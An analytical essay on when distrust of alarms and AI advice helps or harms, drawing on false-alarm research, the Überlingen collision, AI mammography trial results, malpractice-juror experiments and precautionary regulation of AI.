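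The argument depends on responses doing little harm. If each one does more than about 19 units of harm, ignoring the alarms does less harm than responding to them all. Emptying a hospital could easily do that much, but a guard can respond to each alarm by looking at a camera and order an evacuation only if there is smoke.

### The cry wolf effect

People who hear many false alarms may stop responding to true ones, which researchers call the cry wolf effect. *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness* describes a similar effect in Australian magpies that heard eight alarm calls in a row. When there was no snake, the birds were vigilant 59 percent of the time after the first call and 9 percent after the eighth. With a snake present, vigilance fell only from 72 to 56 percent. The magpies had good reason to relax when they saw no snake, but people can't check a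 carbon monoxide alarm this way because the gas is invisible.

The evidence on how strongly people react to false alarms is mixed. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), for which Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false alarm rate bore no relation to the real one, so the real rate was unlikely to reduce their trust.

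Between 1986 and 2004, however, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, other things being equal. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher when that share was one standard deviation higher. Neither surveys nor casualty records settle the question, because surveys rely on self-reports and the records don't show whether victims had ignored a warning.

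Results for drivers are also mixed. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had experienced a false alarm were slower to move over, but two false alarms were no worse than one. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often despite different false alarm rates.

If the effect is real, designers have to account for it, because a warning system can then be too sensitive even when each alarm is worth responding to. A quieter version of the detector above might catch 80 percent of hazards and sound in only 1 percent of safe cases. If people respond to every alarm, the original is better, with total losses of 10,090 units over 100,000 cases compared with 21,079 for the quieter version. But if they respond to 60 percent of the original's alarms and 90 percent of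 the quieter version's, the losses are about 46,000 units with the original and 29,000 with the quieter version. The original is better only if people respond to its alarms at least 88 percent as often as they respond to the quieter version's.

Users can become more patient with false alarms if they know what an alarm means. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* suggests presenting volcano alerts as signs of increased risk instead of predictions of an eruption. An alert that means "the risk is 20 times higher than usual" isn't wrong just because no eruption follows. The article notes that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified even though the volcano didn't erupt, while failures to warn of eruptions elsewhere brought lasting criticism.

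Feedback may help too. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort faulty products from sound ones with an automated aid. Students whose aid was better at the task than they were relied on it too little, but telling them after each decision whether they had been right reduced this. Students also followed an aid that was worse than they were, and feedback didn't stop that. They lost ten points for either kind of wrong decision, so unequal penalties can't explain why they relied on the aid too little or too much.

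### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, issues coordinated instructions, usually for one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

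The two planes were approaching each other at the same height. Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Russian crew of a Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, just as they began to do so, TCAS instructed them to climb and the crew of the other plane, a Boeing, to descend. A copilot with no official duties on the Tupolev pointed out the instruction to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided.

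The controller was much less reliable than he seemed. He was working alone at two stations and on two radio frequencies while his colleague rested, a practice that his managers had tolerated for years. The telephone system had failed, and a visual warning on his radar was out of service. He didn't know about the TCAS instructions, and he told the Tupolev's crew that the other plane was on their right when it was on their left. The crew had reason to doubt him about the plane's position, because they had already discussed a plane approaching from the left and the copilot now pointed it out on that side, but they couldn't have known about the other problems. By the time the TCAS instructions conflicted with the controller's urgent ones, they had already begun to obey him.

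The crew's choice not to follow TCAS was misplaced distrust, whatever they thought of the system. The BFU lists reservations about TCAS as only one possible reason for the pilot's decision, alongside high expectations of air traffic control and ignorance of how TCAS pairs its instructions. It could not determine which applied, and it assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. The Tupolev's manual was also confusing. One passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, while another described air traffic control as the basic protection against collisions and TCAS as a help when contact with controllers was lost.

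TCAS also differs from most other systems in that the value of relying on it depends on what the other crew does. The planes collided about 1,100 feet below their cruising height, after the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the other crew didn't. If the Boeing's crew had also ignored it and stayed level, the planes would probably have missed each other, as they would have if both crews had obeyed. A pilot therefore can't sensibly set her own threshold for relying on TCAS, however good her reasons, because the other crew has to be able to predict her response.

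A common rule solves this problem. Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS instructions even when a controller contradicts them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, similarly said that TCAS instructions take precedence over everything except fundamental dangers such as hitting the ground.

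### Woods and "robophobia"

Legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods believes mistakes like these are part of a much wider pattern. In *Robophobia*, he argues that people hold machines to higher standards than the humans they would replace, and that this bias harms people. Patients prefer human doctors even when told a computer is more effective, and lawyers are reluctant to let software sort documents even though it can do the job better. Woods points out that when Amazon dropped a hiring algorithm that favoured men, the press coverage contained no evidence that the algorithm was worse than the human screening it was meant to replace. He thinks people should ask how a machine compares with the alternative instead of whether it makes mistakes.

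Self-driving cars are his main example. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, mostly without attracting attention. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the governor shut the programme down. He made no comparable change in response to the state's 1,010 deaths that year in crashes with human drivers.

However, these totals don't show which kind of driver was safer. To match the human record with one death, the fleet would need to have driven about a thousandth as far as all the human drivers in the state, which is unlikely for a small test programme. One death is also too few to establish a reliable rate. The car's human test driver failed to intervene, so the crash was partly a failure of supervision. It could have been reasonable to stop the tests until engineers understood the crash, but not to reject all self-driving cars because of it.

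Woods also cites Tesla's own figures, which show one crash for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous features on, compared with one for every 492,000 miles on American roads as a whole. The difference is nearly sevenfold, but the comparison isn't fair. Drivers may switch the features on mostly on easy roads, newer cars may be safer anyway, and the two sources may define crashes differently. A person was also supervising the Tesla, so the figures don't show how safe the car would be alone.

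A self-driving car would have to drive about 1.5 million miles without a crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it crashes less often than the national average. Deaths are far rarer than crashes, so showing that it causes fewer deaths takes far more driving. Waiting for that evidence leads to avoidable deaths if the cars are already safer than human drivers. Suppose they could take over a tenth of American driving and would cause 20 percent fewer deaths per mile. With 40,000 deaths a year, they would save about 800 lives a year. Keeping them off the road for five years until they were nearly perfect would lead to about 4,000 more deaths, provided they were as safe as their makers believed.

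Woods goes further and suggests that accepting a car that is worse than human drivers can be right if wide use would soon make it much better. If the car caused 20 percent more deaths per mile, three years of use on the same scale would kill an extra 2,400 people. A car that caused 90 percent fewer deaths would save 3,600 lives a year, so the early use would save more lives than it took if it brought that car forward by more than eight months. But this gambles many lives on a forecast of how much the car would improve, and engineers might get much of the same improvement from simulations, closed tracks or cars with trained supervisors. In that case, the extra deaths would gain very little.

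### How strong is the case against distrust?

The best reply to Woods is that he is right to ask about the alternative, but his answer is incomplete. He defines a better decision-maker as one that makes fewer errors, although he recognises that people may disagree about what counts as an error. But a decision-maker that makes fewer errors can still do more harm. A car that crashes 20 percent less often but does 30 percent more damage per crash does 4 percent more damage overall. Woods also concedes that one bad algorithm can do more damage over millions of decisions than one bad human. A higher standard for machines is then a response to the harm their errors do, at least where one fault could spread through a whole fleet before anyone can correct it.

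Woods also raises his own objections. A machine may reduce total harm while increasing it for an already disadvantaged group, a useful algorithm may give its maker too much power, and people sometimes trust machines too much. He thinks these objections justify care in particular cases, but not the general hostility he describes.

Woods's evidence for that hostility is weaker than he suggests. He writes that participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues "immediately and almost completely" lost faith in an algorithm after seeing it err. In the first of those experiments, watching the algorithm lowered average confidence in it by about half a point on a five-point scale, which is a meaningful drop but far from a complete one. The insulin patients Lin studied did not lose confidence in their algorithm faster than in themselves.

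Woods proposes reversing the burden of proof by making machines the default for jobs such as driving and surgery, unless someone can show that a human would do better. This suits a system with a long public record, but the maker of a new system usually holds most of the evidence, so the burden would fall on people who have no access to it. Requiring makers to publish results in a form that others can compare with human performance would correct unjustified distrust without assuming that the machine is better.

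### AI in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening now has evidence of this kind. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or screening with AI. The AI sorted the scans into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

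The trial mainly tested whether AI would lead to more interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) reports this as a 12 percent reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from a 35 percent decrease to an 18 percent increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so they could conclude that the AI was not unacceptably worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

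Other results favour AI more clearly. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for double reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI screening detected 29 percent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading by 44 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. A hospital that rejected such a system would need 79 percent more readings to screen the same women. In a Lancet news release quoted by AJMC (2026), Gommers said the time saved might shorten waiting times for patients.

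The benefit to patients is harder to measure. Based on the published rates, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a gain of 1.4. Yet interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers may have been growing slowly enough that the next screening would have caught them, and some might never have caused harm. Showing how many lives the system saves would require longer follow-up.

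Even so, a hospital would have little reason to give up AI-supported screening after a missed cancer. Among 20,000 women, it could expect about 31 interval cancers with AI and 35 with double reading without it. The hospital would learn almost nothing from the first case about whether to switch back, because double reading produces interval cancers at least as often. The trial measured radiologists and AI working together, so its results already include any cases in which a radiologist followed bad advice, but they don't show that AI could safely read mammograms alone.

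### Why silence is less reassuring than an alarm is alarming

A woman recalled for further tests after screening should go, even though most recalls are false alarms. Based on the trial's figures, about 30 percent of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer. A clear result is right far more often, since only about one in 630 women who received one later had an interval cancer. But a woman who finds a lump soon after a clear screening should still see a doctor. If a lump like hers would otherwise mean a 10 percent chance of cancer, a clear result with the trial's accuracy would reduce it only to about 2 percent, which is still high enough to justify the visit.

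The detector with 95 percent accuracy shows the same pattern. If ignoring a fire is 1,000 times as bad as responding, the user should act whenever the chance of a fire is above 0.1 percent. When nothing else suggests a fire, the detector's silence lowers the chance of one from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000, so she has no reason to act. But if she smells smoke and thinks there is an even chance of a fire, silence lowers that chance only to 5 percent, and she should still act. She should therefore respond to either the alarm or the smell of smoke, even without the other.

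The same system can thus deserve trust when it raises an alarm and distrust when it doesn't, if there are other signs of danger. Ignoring a real alarm does more harm than responding to a false one, and wrongly relying on the lack of an alarm does more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution. A single trust score, or a single decision to keep or abandon the system, can't account for both cases.

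### Health advice when no clinician is available

The distinction matters most to people with nobody else to ask. Someone who falls ill at night, far from a clinic, may have to choose between relying on a chatbot's advice and waiting to see what happens. The chatbot's advice to seek urgent care or stay at home is like a detector sounding an alarm or staying silent.

Suppose 1,000 people have worrying symptoms and 50 of them have an emergency. Each hospital visit counts as a loss of 1 unit, and each untreated emergency as a loss of 50. A chatbot tells people to go to hospital in 60 percent of emergencies and 10 percent of other cases. Using their own judgement, people would go in 80 percent of emergencies and 20 percent of other cases. The results below assume that people's mistakes are independent of the chatbot's.

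| How people decide | Emergencies missed | Journeys to hospital | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay at home | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Follow the chatbot | 20 | 125 | 1,125 |
| Follow their own judgement | 10 | 230 | 730 |
| Go if either they or the chatbot think it urgent | 4 | 312 | 512 |

This chatbot misses two emergencies in five, and a hospital would be right to reject it as a replacement for a nurse. But some people would otherwise stay at home whatever happened, and so miss every emergency. For them, following the chatbot reduces the harm from errors by more than half, and they would be worse off if they refused to use it because it had missed an emergency.

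People who can recognise most emergencies themselves do worse if they simply follow the chatbot, because they accept its reassurance when they would otherwise have gone to hospital. They do best by seeking help whenever either their own judgement or the chatbot's advice calls for it. This helps only if the chatbot detects emergencies they would miss. If it detected only those they would have recognised anyway, using it would raise the total cost from 730 to 806 because of the extra false alarms.

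Whether distrusting the chatbot does harm depends on how long or dangerous the journey to a hospital is, as well as on the quality of the chatbot's advice. If the journey counts as a loss of 10 units instead of 1, the total loss is 2,250 for following the chatbot, 2,500 for staying at home, and 3,320 for going whenever either the patient or the chatbot thinks it urgent. In a remote village, a chatbot that rarely raises a false alarm may therefore be more useful than one that is better at finding emergencies.

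## Who pays for each mistake

A villager who follows a chatbot's advice makes the journey to hospital herself and suffers if the advice is wrong. But when a doctor, a personnel manager or a regulator makes a bad choice about whether to rely on AI, most of the harm falls on patients, employees or the public, while the decision-maker faces complaints or a lawsuit. Either trusting or distrusting the AI can therefore be prudent for the person deciding but harmful overall.

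### How blame can reverse a choice

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about which of two treatments a patient needs, and one of them is right. Given everything the doctor knows, the AI has a 60 percent chance of being right. The wrong treatment does the patient 100 units of harm, whoever suggested it. Following the AI therefore causes 40 units of harm on average, and overruling it causes 60.

A mistake harms the doctor much less than the patient, say by 10 units of distress and extra work. If nobody blames her, following the AI harms her by an average of 4 units and overruling it by 6, so the best choice for her is also the best for the patient. Now suppose her colleagues think it's lazy to make a mistake by following a machine, but forgive an error of her own judgement more easily. Their blame adds 20 units of harm in the first case and only 5 in the second. Following the AI now harms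 her by an average of 0.4 × 30 = 12 units and overruling it by 0.6 × 15 = 9. If she considers only the harm to herself, she should overrule it, even though this reduces her average harm by only 3 units and increases the patient's by 20.

Blame can also push the doctor towards following the AI. Suppose the AI has only a 40 percent chance of being right, but her colleagues blame doctors more for wrongly overruling it than for wrongly following it. If the two amounts of blame are swapped, she can expect 9 units of blame for following the AI and 12 for overruling it, so she follows advice that is probably wrong.

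The patient is better off if the doctor follows the AI whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Blame raises the doctor's own threshold to 67 percent in the first case and lowers it to 33 percent in the second. Even heavy blame doesn't change the threshold if it is the same for both mistakes, so a doctor who would lose her licence for either one should still use the patient's threshold of 50 percent.

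### What jurors think of doctors who reject AI advice

Some legal scholars expected the law to discourage reliance on medical AI. American malpractice law has traditionally compared a doctor's conduct with customary care, so a doctor who followed unusual advice from a machine would seem to risk more liability. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI recommended either the usual dose of a drug or one five times as large. Her doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

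In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants, German adults and German doctors. They included doctors because German courts have no lay jury and usually rely on medical experts they appoint. The average ratings are easiest to compare by the dose the patient received.

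| Who rated the decision | Usual dose, AI agreed | Usual dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults (first study) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults (repeat) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

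In the first study, the AI's agreement raised participants' rating of the doctor by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the usual dose raised it by 0.68. Even when the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants rated a doctor who accepted the advice slightly higher than one who rejected it and gave the usual dose. These results give doctors who are worried about lawsuits a reason to follow the AI's advice.

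The repeat with American participants found the same pattern, but the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the pressure to accept advice would grow as medical AI became more common. The smaller effect three years later doesn't support that, although the researchers had also changed the wording of the question. Among German adults, the AI's agreement made almost no difference when the dose was unusual.

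All of these ratings concern cases in which the patient was harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely harm is. If rejecting advice made her 1.5 times as likely to lose a lawsuit after an injury, accepting it would protect her only if doing so made injury less than 1.5 times as likely. A doctor who is confident that the machine is wrong may therefore be safer overruling it, even if jurors would judge her more harshly for a mistake.

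### Radiologists who miss what an AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. Half did when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when an AI had found it.

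This pushes radiologists to accept an AI's alarms. That may be fine for patients when a false alarm leads only to a second look, but a false alarm in a stroke patient could lead doctors to withhold a clot-dissolving drug she needs. The experiment tested only missed abnormalities, so it doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm.

The result could also make radiologists reluctant to use an AI at all. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, warns that missing something an AI has found could be worse for them than missing it without one. But an AI that misses the same thing gives them some protection. If patients sue equally often in every case, the figures imply that having an AI raises a radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit over a missed bleed only if the AI had flagged more than about a quarter of the bleeds she missed. She can keep that share low by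 taking flags seriously, which will probably also help her miss fewer bleeds.

When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, half of the participants sided with the patient. The share fell to a third once participants learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported no bleeding. Bernstein suspects that without this information, people think of AI as magic. The inflated expectations that make users abandon a machine after an error may therefore also make jurors punish a doctor for disagreeing with it.

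Blame also depends on how the radiologist works. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 participants, in which nearly 75 percent blamed a radiologist who had read the scan once and 53 percent blamed one who had read it twice. A second reading takes time and may catch some errors, but the patient in the story suffered brain damage either way. Radiologists could therefore start reading scans twice mainly because it looks careful, whether or not it is the best use of their time.

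### Letting an algorithm decide whom to dismiss

People may also use a machine to deflect blame. In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) expected managers to hand over unpleasant decisions to an algorithm more readily than pleasant ones. They asked 288 students and young professionals in Germany to imagine that they were executives predicting the future performance of ten software engineers. Half were told that the company would promote the best and the other half that it would dismiss the worst. Participants could make the predictions themselves or leave them to an algorithm that was about equally accurate. Some first watched the algorithm make ten predictions and saw how far off each was.

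Participants left the decision to the algorithm in 25 percent of dismissal cases and 21 percent of promotion cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Any wish to avoid blame therefore increased reliance only weakly. Seeing the algorithm err had a larger and clearer effect, reducing the share who used it from 30 to 15 percent.

The experiment is a weak test of blame avoidance, because nobody lost a job and no participant faced an angry employee. Maasland and Weißmüller varied how unpleasant the decision was and assumed that blame would vary with it. A real manager might be more eager to say that the computer made the decision. She would then avoid some of the anger, while an employee the algorithm had misjudged would still lose his income.

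### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Defensive decision-making means choosing an option because it would be easy to justify if things went wrong, even though another option would probably serve the client better. For example, a doctor might order a scan she considers unnecessary because nobody will criticise her for being thorough.

It isn't yet clear whether doctors better protect themselves from liability by following medical AI or by overriding it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a doctor could be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a correct one. It also cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes the concern that doctors will feel pressure to defer to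 AI against their own judgement once it becomes part of standard care. A cautious doctor might therefore avoid an AI now and defer to it in five years, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

Doctors respond to the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame jurors would assign. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one doctor asked "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Another thought a psychiatrist who trusted a machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. The mock jurors in the cancer experiments were more forgiving of doctors who had followed the machine. A doctor who rejects good advice for fear of a lawsuit may therefore harm her patient without protecting herself, although jurors might react differently to a suicide than to a wrong dose.

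Hospitals and developers also have their own costs, and *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) predicts that liability will influence both groups. For example, if courts blame a developer for every disease its program misses but never for a false alarm, the developer has a reason to make the program more sensitive. Doctors then spend time on the extra alarms, and healthy patients undergo the extra tests.

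### Precaution and permission

Governments can also err in two ways, by stopping a harmless new technology or by allowing a harmful one. The precautionary principle, which emerged in West Germany in the 1970s, is mainly meant to prevent the second mistake. Under its best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not wait for full scientific certainty before taking cost-effective action. Stricter versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, and under the strictest, they must provide evidence that the damage will not happen.

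In *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) see the mild version as a correction to a scientific convention. Scientists usually set their tests so that a harmless product has only a 5 percent chance of being judged harmful. They use the same 5 percent whether missing a harm would be a nuisance or a disaster. Under the principle, governments should act on weaker evidence when missing a harm would be much worse than a false alarm.

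Kaivanto's *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) extends this argument to AI. The innovation principle, which an industry forum has promoted in the European Union since 2013, is that regulators should consider how their rules affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that the mild versions of the two principles are compatible, because the losses from both kinds of mistake belong in one calculation. The calculation is the same as for snakes and sticks, except that the false alarm is stopping a harmless technology and the miss is allowing a harmful one.

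Kaivanto describes the possible results as red, amber and green lights. If wrongly allowing the technology is bad enough, almost any evidence would exceed the threshold for intervening, so the regulator should intervene without waiting for more (red). If wrongly stopping it is bad enough, the regulator should permit it at once (green). In between, the evidence could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor (amber).

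Whether a safety test is worth waiting for depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other and how well the test separates harmful products from harmless ones. Suppose a product is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and wrongly allowing a harmful one is 100 times as bad as wrongly stopping a harmless one. Harmful products score higher on average, but scores vary within each group. If the two averages are one standard deviation apart, the best threshold would stop 99.998 percent of harmless products, so the test is not worth waiting for. If they are three standard deviations apart, the best threshold would clear almost half of the harmless products and only about 0.1 percent of the harmful ones, so the test is worth waiting for.

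Waiting is safe only if the product can't do much damage in the meantime. Kaivanto's answer is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product for a limited time and on a limited scale while the regulator watches. In 2024, Britain's medicines regulator opened a sandbox called AI Airlock for AI medical devices intended for the National Health Service.

The calculation also depends on whose losses the regulator counts. Kaivanto notes that they can be totalled for a group of individuals, an organisation, a region or a whole society, and he uses the total for society. That total has to include any harm from the intervention itself. For example, when governments phased out refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, some replacements were much more expensive, which could slow the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries.

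### Why general-purpose models are harder to judge

Kaivanto thinks this method works for particular uses of AI but not for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because their uses are open-ended. Some users will misuse a model, by accident or on purpose, and people can combine it with other tools in ways its developer didn't foresee. Many models can also run on a user's own computer, so they spread easily across borders. Nobody can list all the possible interventions and the losses from getting each one wrong, so he concludes that no one can credibly estimate the ratio.

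An incomplete list doesn't always prevent a decision, since a regulator needs to know only which side of a threshold the ratio falls on. With general-purpose models, however, people disagree enormously about both costs. Some expect unprecedented improvements in human life, and others fear extinction. Kaivanto also expects opposing interest groups to contest every figure. If people stop trusting the science, he argues, evidence can no longer bring them to agree, and each group will demand a halt or a go-ahead according to its own view of the costs. Regulators may do better to judge one use or one restriction at a time, since a developer's 11-day pause, for example, is easier to assess than a permanent ban.

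Critics of precaution would put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. Kaivanto cites Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, who argue that speculative worries should not hold back AI's concrete benefits. He also cites Adam Thierer, who would allow new technologies by default and deal with problems later, unless there is a compelling case that the technologies will do serious harm. Dealing with problems later is sensible when people will notice the harm and can repair it, but it offers little protection against the irreversible damage that the precautionary principle is meant to prevent. Many of AI's benefits are also forecasts, so critics can't dismiss the risks merely because they are uncertain.

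A stronger criticism, which Kaivanto and Kwon attribute to Cass Sunstein, John Graham and Frank Cross, is that precautions carry their own risks. Banning a diagnostic program because it might miss cancers is dangerous if radiologists miss more without it. The strictest version of the principle doesn't resolve this problem, because it could forbid both the program and the ban, whereas the mild version allows people to weigh the harm from each.

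Regulators also face personal consequences for their mistakes. The victims of a harmful product know who approved it, while people who would have benefited from a product the regulator stopped may never find out. Kaivanto and Kwon add that people tend to judge harm from action more severely than harm from inaction. A regulator who wants to avoid criticism may therefore be too cautious for the public's good, even if she understands the evidence perfectly.

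### Adaptive for whom?

An animal that jumps away from a stick wastes its own energy, and if it stays beside a snake it risks its own life, so Haselton and Nettle didn't need to ask whose losses their rule should count. Anyone who calls a professional's distrust of AI adaptive does need to ask. The doctor who overrules an AI with a 60 percent chance of being right has made a choice that is good for her career but bad for her patient. We can't settle the matter by adding what she loses from being blamed to the patient's harm, because some of that loss may be compensation paid to the patient.

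Institutions can bring the doctor's losses from each mistake more in line with the patient's. A court could ask whether the doctor had good reasons at the time, and tell jurors how often the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that doctors record their reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, other than that the system made it. If these reasons protected the doctor in the example equally whichever way she decided, she would go back to the patient's threshold of 50 percent.

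The harm from mistakes can also fall unevenly among the people a decision is meant to protect. A more sensitive cancer test helps women who have cancer, while most of the additional false alarms fall on women who don't. But a woman doesn't know before the screening which group she is in, so she has reason to accept the test if it does more good than harm on average. A doctor's defensive distrust can't be justified this way, because her patients would object to it even before they knew which of them it would harm.
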